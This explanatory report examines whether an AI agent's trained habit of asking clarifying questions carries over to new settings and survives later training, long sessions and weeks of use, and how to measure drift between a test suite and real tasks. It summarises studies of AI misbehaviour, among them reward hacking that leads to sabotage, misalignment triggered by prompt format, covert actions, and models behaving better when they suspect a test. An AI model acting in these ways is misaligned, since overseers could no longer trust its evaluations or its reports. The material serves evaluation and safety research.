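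The researchers then gave the model 500 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets it had not trained on, without any accompanying table or text. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. Some of these requests were sensible. For example, when a question referred to the Oscar for best director "this month", the model asked which year the user meant. Li and colleagues conclude that the model remained selective about when to ask outside its training domain.

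The low rates show that the model had not learned to ask about everything. But they combine clear and ambiguous questions, so they are neither ask rates nor over-asking rates. A model that had almost stopped asking about ambiguity would produce similar figures. This is a real possibility for NQ Open. Its questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries that is also the source of AmbigNQ, another dataset in the paper. The authors list 79% of AmbigNQ's questions as ambiguous. If even half of the NQ Open sample were ambiguous in that sense, the model would have asked on at most 19% of the ambiguous questions.

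The test changed the subject and removed the tables, but the model still received short English questions. Its system prompt still listed clarification as an available action and told it to clarify if the question was ambiguous, a reminder the company's users would not normally add. The paper also describes the method as transferring to AmbigNQ and to AbgCoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, but the researchers trained the model again on each dataset. Those results show that the training method works on other data, but they do not show whether a model trained on one kind of question asks for clarification appropriately on another.

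### Asking in unseen games

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to ask when a question would improve the outcome of the task. From the same point in an interaction, the agent asked a particular question in some continuations and proceeded in its own way in others. The difference in average final score gave the value of the question. The agent learned from these outcomes, and a small additional network, the controller, learned to predict a question's value without running both versions. In use, the controller asks a question only if it predicts a gain. This is closer to the cost rule than to the wording rule, because a vague request does not justify a question if the answer would not change the outcome.

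The researchers used four simulated environments from a benchmark called UserGym. They trained on Travel, in which the agent finds out a user's preferences and recommends options, and on Turtle, in which it works out the explanation of a puzzle. They then tested the agent and its controller, without further training, on Intention, in which the agent recovers details missing from a request, and on Telepathy, a version of twenty questions. For comparison, the table also shows a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, which is a simpler method. Each score is an average over three runs, and the Intention scores are not percentages.

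| Environment | Used in training? | Original model | Trained on demonstrations | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Yes | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Turtle | Yes | 18.0 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| Intention | No | 185.5 | 198.3 | 209.2 |
| Telepathy | No | 49.1 | 39.0 | 57.7 |

CLEAT improved all four scores, but by proportionally less in the new environments (13% and 17%) than in Travel and Turtle (138% and 66%). The model trained on demonstrations almost doubled its score in Travel but lost ten points in Telepathy, which also depends on asking questions. A developer who looked only at Travel would have thought both methods worked.

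These scores measure the outcome of each game, not how often the agent asked when it should have. An agent playing twenty questions already knows that it must ask, so a better score may reflect better choices of question. The tasks also shared a fixed component that proposed information the controller might request, another that turned each request into a question, and the model that simulated the users. Neither Intention nor Telepathy directly tests whether an agent notices on its own that something is missing while doing another job, as the company's agent must.

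### From conversation to agentic work

All three experiments used the same basic format in training and testing. Research on other trained behaviours has looked at what happens when the format changes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on real coding environments, where it learned to reward hack, that is, to earn rewards without doing the work as intended. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. After safety training with ordinary chat-style prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

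Dubiński and colleagues found that a much smaller change of format can be enough. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful chat replies and code with security holes that the user had not requested. Earlier work had shown that training on such insecure code alone could make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With the mixture, this problem seemed to disappear. When the code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked the same questions and used a system prompt to tell the model to format its answer as a Python string, the figure rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. In both cases, only the format resembled the code in the training data.

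The subject of a prompt could have a similar effect. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These effects varied in size. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful chat examples after the insecure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to almost zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding prompt. In another experiment, users in the training data said that the insecure code was for teaching. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions with a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The researchers call this pattern conditional misalignment.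 A model can show it even if it gives no misaligned answers to standard questions, though the extent of the misalignment varies between models.

Their experiments concern bad behaviour that persists in particular contexts, but the same kind of learning could also leave good behaviour missing from some contexts, which is the company's worry. If the company rewards its agent for asking in conversations and for finishing jobs without interruption in a code repository, the agent can satisfy both by behaving differently in each setting. A test suite of conversations would then show a high ask rate that does not apply to coding.

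### Anti-scheming training and tests that look like tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI found much stronger transfer in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025). They trained models to reason, before responding, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

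This is good evidence that training can affect behaviour across many new situations. However, the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The study's tasks varied widely but were all tests, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising them as tests. If so, the improvement would be smaller in real use.

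The company would have the same difficulty with an agent that asks more when it suspects a test. The company would need to vary the test tasks and also include some that the agent could not easily distinguish from real work, because variety alone would not solve the problem if every task still looked artificial.

### Which differences the behaviours have crossed

The evidence for transfer is strongest where only the subject matter and details of the task changed. HiL-Bench, CLEAT and the anti-scheming study all found improvements on such tasks, although the gains in asking were much smaller than on tasks like those in training. The company can reasonably expect training on examples of asking in office work to help somewhat with coding, but the 79% from its suite may not apply there.

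The three studies of asking used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues note that their method is untested on substantially larger ones. The anti-scheming study found near-complete transfer in o3, a leading model when OpenAI released it. A more capable model may learn more general rules, but the studies also trained different behaviours in different ways, so comparing them cannot show whether it does.

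Moving between chat and agentic work is a greater risk. In both studies that found behaviour tied to a format, the model had learned bad behaviour in one setting and good behaviour in another. The risk to the company's agent is therefore greatest if its coding training rewarded completing tasks and seldom gave it a reason to ask. If the company trained it to ask in both settings, the results from MacDiarmid and colleagues are more reassuring, because varied safety training reduced the problem in their study.

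There is much less evidence on whether the behaviour carries over to longer tasks. CLEAT limited the model's context to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and CIGAsk limited prompts to 6,144 tokens. An agent that has read a large workbook and worked through dozens of steps may have far more text in its context when it encounters a gap. HiL-Bench is closer to this situation because its agents discover gaps as they work, but the transfer test did not compare short tasks with long ones.

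None of the transfer tests isolated the effect of stakes on asking. CIGAsk penalised every missed ambiguity equally, and in HiL-Bench any unresolved blocker led to failure. A model could do well on both without learning that deleting a database calls for more caution than choosing a font.

The tests also relied on simulated users or stored answers, so they offer little evidence about how the agent would treat different people. The quality of the answers matters. When Li and colleagues used a much smaller model instead of GPT-4o as the simulated user in training, the trained model's ask rate on ambiguous PACIFIC questions was 46.2% instead of 87.3%. In a check of eight cases, the smaller simulator's answer matched the user's intention only once. Asking was less useful with such a user, and the model learned to do it less. An agent trained with consistently helpful users has had no practice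 with a manager who replies "just use your judgement".

### Conditions to vary in the test suite

The company can start from tasks that resemble its training data and change one condition at a time. The table shows how this might work for the request to clean up the customer list.

| Condition | Close to training | Further from training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or agent | The user discusses the clean-up in a conversation | The agent is editing the live customer database |
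| Domain | Customer records | A code repository or a set of supplier contracts |
| Length | The gap is in the opening instruction | The gap appears in a file at step 40 |
| Stakes | The list is a copy that takes a minute to restore | The list has no backup |
| Who is speaking | An employee who answers questions fully | A terse manager, another AI agent, or someone who does not reply |

If the ambiguity and its consequences stay the same, the agent should ask equally often in chat and agentic work, across domains, and in short and long tasks. It should ask more often when the stakes are higher. If it asks no more often when the backup is gone, that would suggest it is reacting to the wording and ignoring the cost of a mistake. When the speaker changes, how often it should ask depends on how predictable the new speaker's wishes are, as in the block-building game, where guessing was safe with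 Pia but not with Lisa.

Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions are combined. For example, the agent might still ask in a long conversation and in a short coding task, but stop asking in a long coding task. With two settings for each of the five conditions, there are 32 combinations. A standard half-fraction design uses 16 of them and can still separate the effects of each condition and each pair of conditions, if interactions among three or more are negligible. With 20 ambiguous tasks per combination, the company would need 320 ambiguous tasks, and could compare 160 in one setting of any condition with 160 in the other. It should also include a clear version of each task, because an agent that asks more in a new setting may be asking more on clear tasks too.

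## What later training, long sessions and weeks of use do to it

A test suite usually checks an agent once, in short sessions, soon after training. Six weeks later, the developer may have trained the model again, some jobs may run to hundreds of steps, and the agent may have collected notes about the people it works for. Each of these can lower the ask rate in a different way. More training changes the weights. A long session leaves the system unchanged but adds to the text that the model processes before it asks or acts. Weeks of use can change the agent's memory, its instructions and the tasks users bring, even if the weights stay fixed.

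### Later training

Fine-tuning stores the tendency to ask in the same weights that the model uses for everything else. If the company later trains its agent to write better spreadsheet formulas, the updates can also change the ask rate, unless some of the new tasks call for questions. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) gave an early example of a related problem, in which fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

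The ability to ask can disappear in the same way. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, trained a robot arm to handle instructions such as "Put the fruit on the plate" when it is unclear which fruit the user means. The robot's planner is a small model that processes images and text, and its executor moves the arm. In the first stage of training, the planner learned from 1,150 synthetic dialogues, each with one to three clarifying questions. The second stage used 410 demonstrations in which people steered the arm by remote control. Each came with the full, unambiguous instruction, so none called for a question.

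When Lin and colleagues let the second stage of training change all or part of the planner, the planner lost the ability to ask, and the robot's success rate on the fruit task was zero. When they froze the planner and trained only the executor and an adapter connecting the two, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials. The adapter was also necessary, since freezing the planner without one again gave a success rate of zero.

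The company's risk is probably smaller, because moving an arm differs much more from dialogue than coding does from office work, and the planner had only 2 billion parameters. The comparison varied which parts to train and how to connect them, but it didn't test mixing some of the earlier dialogues into the second stage. Mixing in earlier data would be the more practical safeguard for the company, because its agent has no separate planner to freeze. Every later round of training could include some ambiguous tasks, along with clear ones to keep the over-asking rate down.

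OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of whether the effects of early training in good conduct survive later training. Midtraining comes between pretraining on general text and the post-training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Tice and colleagues (2026) had found that training on invented documents about misbehaving AI systems made models misbehave more, and that documents about well-behaved systems might make them misbehave less.

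The OpenAI researchers made three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They midtrained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well and another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and gave the third no midtraining. All three then went through the same post-training in mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

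| Tests after post-training | Similarity to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems | Close | The model trained on good conduct scored best and the one trained on bad conduct worst |
| Chat | Further | The two midtrained models scored about the same on most tests, and as well as or better than the third |
| Agentic tasks | Furthest | The average scores of the three models did not differ significantly |

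Even on the multiple-choice questions, the gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues had reported (roughly 75% aligned answers against 60%). On one chat benchmark, the model trained on bad conduct did better than the one trained on good conduct. The researchers suggest that documents about misaligned AI may make such failures more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour more efficiently afterwards.

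Post-training did not erase the effect entirely, since a gap remains on the multiple-choice questions. On agentic tasks, the effect may have faded during post-training or may never have existed, and we can't tell which from the final averages. The study also ran each condition only once, and the documents told stories about AI systems without giving the model any practice. Still, the result gives the company little reason to rely on early documents that explain when to ask. It should run its test suite, including agentic tasks, on the model after the last stage of training.

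### One long session

A language model processes its context, the text of the session so far, each time it produces another token (a word or part of a word). Its attention layers give every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. An instruction at the start therefore competes with everything that comes later. Suppose the instruction has m tokens, the context has n, and each token of the instruction gets k times the weight of any other token. The instruction's share of the total weight is

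share = m × k / (m × k + n − m).

With m = 50 and k = 100, the share is 84% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 5% in one of 100,000. Real models have many attention heads, which can learn to focus more sharply on an instruction as the context grows, so the instruction's influence need not fall this fast. Models also tend to continue patterns in their context, and after forty steps without a question, the agent's context contains forty examples of not asking.

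Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the main experiment, the system prompt gave the agent the goal of reducing the portfolio's carbon emissions but told it to maximise profits first, for up to 64 rounds of trading. The agent then had to return to the original goal. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with that goal in a run with no profit phase, minus the share it invested that way after a profit phase. If the shares were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2. A separate score measured how far the agent failed to sell the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier.

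All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on the investment measure in all 240 of its runs, including some that followed more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. It tended only slightly to keep old stocks. Across the models, failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong stocks.

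To test whether distance alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and actions with random text, and drift rose with the number of these examples. GPT-4o mini also drifted less when it continued a history that Claude had produced. These comparisons suggest the content of a long history matters more than its length. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

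The models are old, and their goals came from a prompt, whereas the company trained its agent to ask. A trained tendency does not depend on a sentence at the top of the context, so dilution should affect it less. But the agent still needs earlier text to notice ambiguity. If a user says at the start to leave a configuration file alone, then at step 200 asks for a longer timeout, which is set in that file, the agent can notice the contradiction only if the first instruction still influences it. A long run of steps without questions could also weaken a trained tendency to ask, because the context then shows a pattern of not asking.

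Another study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), measured what happens when models fail to ask early on. It split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. Until then, the model should ask for the numbers or wait for them.

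Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39% worse when an instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces together in a list, they performed at 95% of the whole-instruction level, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. The models often filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed a full answer too early and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the missing facts.

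The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. The 90th percentile, which represents a good run, fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. A model could therefore do the same task well in one run and badly in another.

This is evidence that early guesses hurt performance, but not that models become less likely to ask questions as a long session goes on. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance dropped as soon as the researchers split an instruction across two turns, and splitting it into more pieces made little further difference. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also disputes the cause. It notes that the simulated users did not correct the models' wrong assumptions, and attributes the failures to a mismatch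 between what users express and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Under either explanation, a question at the start would have prevented many of the errors.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift within a conversation levels off. At each turn t, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those from GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

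D(t) = Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)], summed over the possible next tokens y,

where q is the tested model's distribution and p is the reference's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. In one task, three small or medium-sized open models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user pushed for a chattier style. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a set goal. Divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models but did not keep rising.

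Reminding the simulated customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judging model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. Reminders did not always help in the rewriting task, where the estimated long-run divergence of the larger Llama model rose slightly from 14.8 to 15.7.

Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling off by a restoring force that pulls divergence back when it gets high. To test this, they fitted the line

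D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

and took a negative b as a sign of the force. But b would also be negative if divergence simply varied at random around a fixed level, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. With independent random variation, the expected slope is about −1. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, so they are weak evidence for a force. The steadier finding is that divergence did not climb over the turns that the researchers observed.

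This conflicts with Arike and colleagues' results less than it seems to. The rewriting task lasted eight turns, while the trading runs could exceed 100,000 tokens. Divergence also averages over everything a model might write next, so it could stay level while the model stopped asking questions, which make up a small part of its output. Even if divergence has stopped rising, it may still be too high. Emphasis helped in both studies. In a version of the trading task where emails and news articles pressed the agent to abandon its goal, stating that goal more forcefully in the system prompt significantly reduced drift in every model.

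If the company's agent asks less often late in long sessions, this is a transfer failure rather than drift, even though it develops over time, because the system has not changed. The overall ask rate can still fall from week to week if sessions get longer. Suppose the agent asks on 80% of ambiguous tasks in short sessions and 50% in long ones. If the share of these tasks arriving in short sessions falls from two-thirds to one-third, the overall rate falls from 70% to 60%. To detect the lower ask rate of long sessions in a replay, the company has to store the whole session up to the ambiguous instruction, because replaying the instruction alone would test the agent in a short session.

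### Weeks of use with frozen weights

Today's large models generally do not learn from their users during deployment. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying a model, and argues that an evaluation of the frozen model stays valid until the next update. The weights do stay fixed between updates, but several other things can change in six weeks.

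| What changes | Example | Verdict if the ask rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | The agent saves a note that a manager dislikes interruptions | Drift |
| Instructions that the agent or its operator rewrites | A new rule tells the agent to finish each request in one reply | Drift |
| The model behind a name | The provider replaces the model but keeps its name | Drift |
| Users' habits | Users start to include dates when they ask for a room | Persistence or transfer failure |

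Some notes, such as a record that a user always wants duplicates merged, rightly reduce the number of questions. A note that the user dislikes interruptions is different, because it resolves no ambiguity and could discourage every kind of question. Suppose that each week 8% of the users without such a note acquire one, and that it halves the agent's ask rate for them, from 70% to 35%. After five weeks, 34% of users have the note. If all users send similar tasks, the overall rate is

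0.66 × 70 + 0.34 × 35 = 58%.

This would account for the company's whole decline between week 1 and week 6 without any change to the weights or the task mix.

The overall ask rate can fall because users learn to write better instructions. If they start supplying dates and file names, two-thirds of the tasks with missing information may become clear and drop out of the mix. The week-1 mix of 30/50/20 would then become 12.5/62.5/25, and the overall ask rate would fall by five points to 65%, even though the agent asks as often as before on each type of task.

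Self-edited instructions can have much larger effects. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) kept the model and tools of a simulated telecoms support agent fixed. After each of ten batches of 42 tasks, an automated process reviewed the agent's failed conversations and edited its system prompt. The batches alternated between periods of mostly picture-messaging problems and periods of mostly mobile-data problems. Hsu and Lu tested the agent on 66 other tasks and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

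They compared ordinary text editing with a method that stores the rules as a graph whose links show how they relate. Before each update, this method checks the rules near the edited ones for contradictions and duplicates. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Original prompt | After 6 updates | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, text editing | 9% | 22% | 24% | 19% |
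| Tasks passed, graph with checks | 9% | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| Prompt length in characters, text editing | 23,363 | 59,668 | 73,822 | 82,592 |
| Prompt length in characters, graph with checks | 23,363 | 42,902 | 46,471 | 51,413 |

The frozen model's pass rate ranged from 9% to 66% depending on its instructions, so an evaluation can become outdated even if the weights don't change. The graph method also used about six times as many model calls per update, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from its structure.

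Hsu and Lu also followed each method as the task mix shifted and then shifted back. The pass rate on mobile-data tasks fell by 50 percentage points in the first cycle with text editing and never recovered, while with the graph it fell by 23 points and later recovered. They call the pattern "illustrative rather than replicated" because it rests on a single run per method.

They measured success at tasks, not deferral, but such a process could easily remove deferral. Suppose that most tasks in the company's third week are clear. The logged failures will then include many needless questions and few bad guesses, so the process may add a rule against asking. That rule will still be there when ambiguous tasks return. The company could keep its instructions on asking in a part of the prompt that the process cannot change, though a new rule elsewhere might still conflict with them.

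The model itself can also change without the company's knowledge. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and GPT-5 graded each reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as flattery or endorsing a delusion. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with an August benchmark run that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name in OpenAI's API. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

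GPT-4o behaved much the same on both dates, which makes a change in the test procedure a less likely explanation. The probable cause is an update by OpenAI. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can point this kind of API name at a new version. It also describes an earlier comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version the same question twice, the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other, so some variation is normal even without an update.

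The change Kirgis and colleagues found was an improvement, and it shows that behaviour can change a lot in two months, in either direction. They also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, so even an up-to-date API test may not describe the system people use.

None of these studies measured how often a deployed model asks about ambiguity from one week to the next. They show that memory, instructions and updates could plausibly lower the ask rate, but they don't provide a typical rate of decline to compare with the company's twelve-point drop.

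### When one session influences the next

Agents that share files can influence one another. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers too often assume a model will keep the motives it had at the start of deployment. A harmful tendency might appear only on rare, ambitious tasks that no test included, then spread to other copies of the model through shared code, memory files or the internet. As a partial precedent, Redwood cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, where its own posts could become part of its later input.

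Redwood Research is mainly concerned with agents that adopt ambitious long-term goals, because they would have a reason to pass those goals on to other copies. It considers this quite unlikely at present, since current models are not reliable or stealthy enough and plan poorly over long periods. A habit of guessing gives an agent no such reason, but its guesses could still spread by accident. If one copy of the company's agent guesses that "old customers" means those who have not bought anything for a year and writes this into a shared file, other copies may treat the definition as settled and repeat the mistake without asking.

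Continual learning, in which a model's weights change during use, would make such effects harder to reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says continual learning has not yet arrived at scale for leading models. The initiative gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Most people who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it. A company can delete a harmful note from an agent's memory, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

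The habit of asking could weaken in the same way, because a question delays users immediately, while they may not discover a wrong guess for weeks. In the earlier example, a question took two minutes and restoring wrongly deleted customers took five hours. If the agent guesses wrong 5% of the time, guessing loses an average of 15 minutes, compared with two for a question, so it should ask. But 95 out of 100 guesses will satisfy the user and save two minutes. An agent that learned from immediate reactions would therefore learn to guess, unless the developer waited for the damage from the other five to appear before using the feedback.

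## Measuring how far a test suite is from real tasks

The company can measure how much production tasks differ from those in the suite without judging any of the agent's replies. It needs only the suite and a sample of real tasks, which could come from a pilot, an earlier product or the first week of production.

### Comparing the shares of each type

The simplest method is to label every task by type and compare the shares. Total variation distance (TV) adds up the differences and halves the result:

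TV = ½ × Σ |p(type) − q(type)|, summed over the types,

where p is a type's share of the suite and q is its share of production. In the running example, missing information falls from 60% to 30%, several readings rises from 30% to 50%, and contradictory instructions rises from 10% to 20%. The differences are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the distance is 30 points. This is the share of the suite's tasks that the company would have to replace to match the production mix. The distance is 0 if the mixes are the same and 100 points if they have no types in common.

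The measured distance depends on how finely the company divides the tasks. If it treats all ambiguous tasks as one type, the distance is zero. If it uses many narrow types, chance alone produces a large distance. With the three types above, a sample of 100 production tasks would show an average distance of about 5 points even if the true mix matched the suite's. With thirty equally common types, the average would be about 22 points.

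A chi-squared test shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. For each task type, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. If 100 production tasks split 30/50/20 and the suite's mix would give 60/30/10, the total is 15 + 13.3 + 10 = 38.3. Chance would produce a total above 6 only 5% of the time. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which describes a monitor for language models that choose between set options, applies a similar test to the model's last 50 decisions. Simulations set its alarm level so that at most 5% of streams with no shift trigger an alarm.

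Labelling errors can also affect the measured distance. If a grader confuses the types in the same way in both sets, the errors can make the distance look smaller but not larger. If it makes more mistakes on production tasks, perhaps because real users write less clearly, the measured distance could be too large or too small.

### How far the ask rate can move

A distance of 30 points does not mean that the ask rate will change by 30 points. It means that 30 points of weight have moved from some types to others. Each point that moves changes the overall rate by at most the gap between the highest and lowest separate rates. If those rates stay the same, then

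|R(production) − R(suite)| ≤ TV × (highest r − lowest r).

Here the limit is 0.30 × (90 − 40) = 15 points, and the actual change is 9. Twenty points of weight moved from missing information to several readings, where the ask rate is 20 points lower, which reduced R by 4 points. The other ten moved to contradictory instructions, where the rate is 50 points lower, which reduced R by 5. R would fall by the full 15 points only if the production mix were 30/30/40, with all 30 points of weight moving to contradictory instructions.

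The limit no longer holds if the agent asks less often within a type. In an earlier example, 40% of the tasks with several readings looked precise, and the agent asked on only 10% of those. This reduced its rate for the whole type from 70% to 46%. With the week-1 mix, R would then be 58%, 21 points below the suite's figure, although the mixes are still 30 points apart.

The company could fix this by making precise-looking tasks a fourth type. The distance would stay at 30 points, but the separate rates would range from 10% to 90%, so the limit would rise to 24 points. However, the suite contains no precise-looking tasks, so the company can't use it to measure the 10% rate.

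### Comparing the text of the tasks

A comparison of shares can reveal only differences that the company thought to label, but text embeddings can reveal others. An embedding model turns each task into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The company can compare the lists for the test suite with those for real tasks using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) developed into a statistical test.

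The method needs a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

which equals 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. The setting σ controls how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = average k within the suite + average k within production − 2 × average k between the two.

If the suite and production tasks come from the same distribution, a suite task is on average as similar to a production task as to another suite task, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the suite, 0.5 within production and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3.

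An MMD² of 0.3 is hard to interpret on its own, so the company can use a permutation test to compare it with the values chance would produce. The company pools all the tasks, assigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD², repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference between the test suite and the real tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

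Gretton and colleagues also show how to locate the difference. For any task, the company can take its average similarity to suite tasks and subtract its average similarity to production tasks. The production tasks with the lowest scores come from areas the suite covers poorly. The calculation compares every pair of tasks, so 10,000 tasks require about 50 million comparisons, but there is a faster approximate version.

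MMD limits how far the ask rate can change, but the limit is of little practical use. MMD is the largest difference between the two sets' averages for any function in a family of smooth functions. The ask rate is the average of a(x), the probability of asking on task x, so if a(x) varied smoothly with the embedding, a small MMD would guarantee a small change in the ask rate. But adding a date to "book a room for the review" barely changes the embedding, and it should change the agent's response from asking to acting.

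Embeddings can also miss the source of the ambiguity. "Email the Q3 price list to all customers" has the same embedding whether the folder holds one Q3 price list or two. The company could embed the folder's contents as well, but in a long text the detail that matters may have little effect on the embedding.

Researchers have begun to apply such measures to the inputs of language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tries to detect when someone is sending a model many queries in order to copy it. Each query may look normal, so the method compares the embeddings of a whole window of traffic with those of normal traffic. The same reasoning applies to a slow change in the company's tasks. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used four measures to compare prompts in 192 settings and found significant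 shifts over time, between user groups and between regions.

### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

Another approach is to train a program to guess where each task came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the method in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of suite and production tasks and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
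3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out tasks has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. With 200 tasks this is 3.5 points, so an accuracy above about 56% is unlikely to be chance. Small differences between the sets take many more tasks to detect. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, an 80% chance of a significant result requires about 67 held-out tasks if the classifier's true accuracy is 65%, and about 620 if it is 55%.

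Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD because the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance. In the running example, a classifier that sees only a task's type should guess "suite" for missing information and "production" for everything else. It will be correct on 60% of suite tasks and 70% of production tasks, or 65% overall, which is 50% plus half the distance of 30%.

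A classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the distance between the two sets of texts. If a classifier that reads the full text is 95% accurate, the distance is at least 90 points. The agent may always ask on one task and never on another, so the range of a(x) can be 100 points. The limit on the change in R would then be at least 90 points, which is almost useless to the company. A comparison that is better at finding differences between texts is not necessarily better at predicting behaviour.

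*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several tests on two sets of images altered in many ways, such as by rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often each test detected the change.

| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the class probabilities that an existing classifier assigns | 47% | 70% | 79% |
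| Compare only the classes that it predicts (chi-squared) | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The trained classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, because it had to learn the difference from half of the data. The best method reused an existing classifier. The company could do the equivalent by comparing the probabilities that the task-labelling program gives to each task type, not only its final labels. The results may not carry over exactly, since Rabanser and colleagues tested only images.

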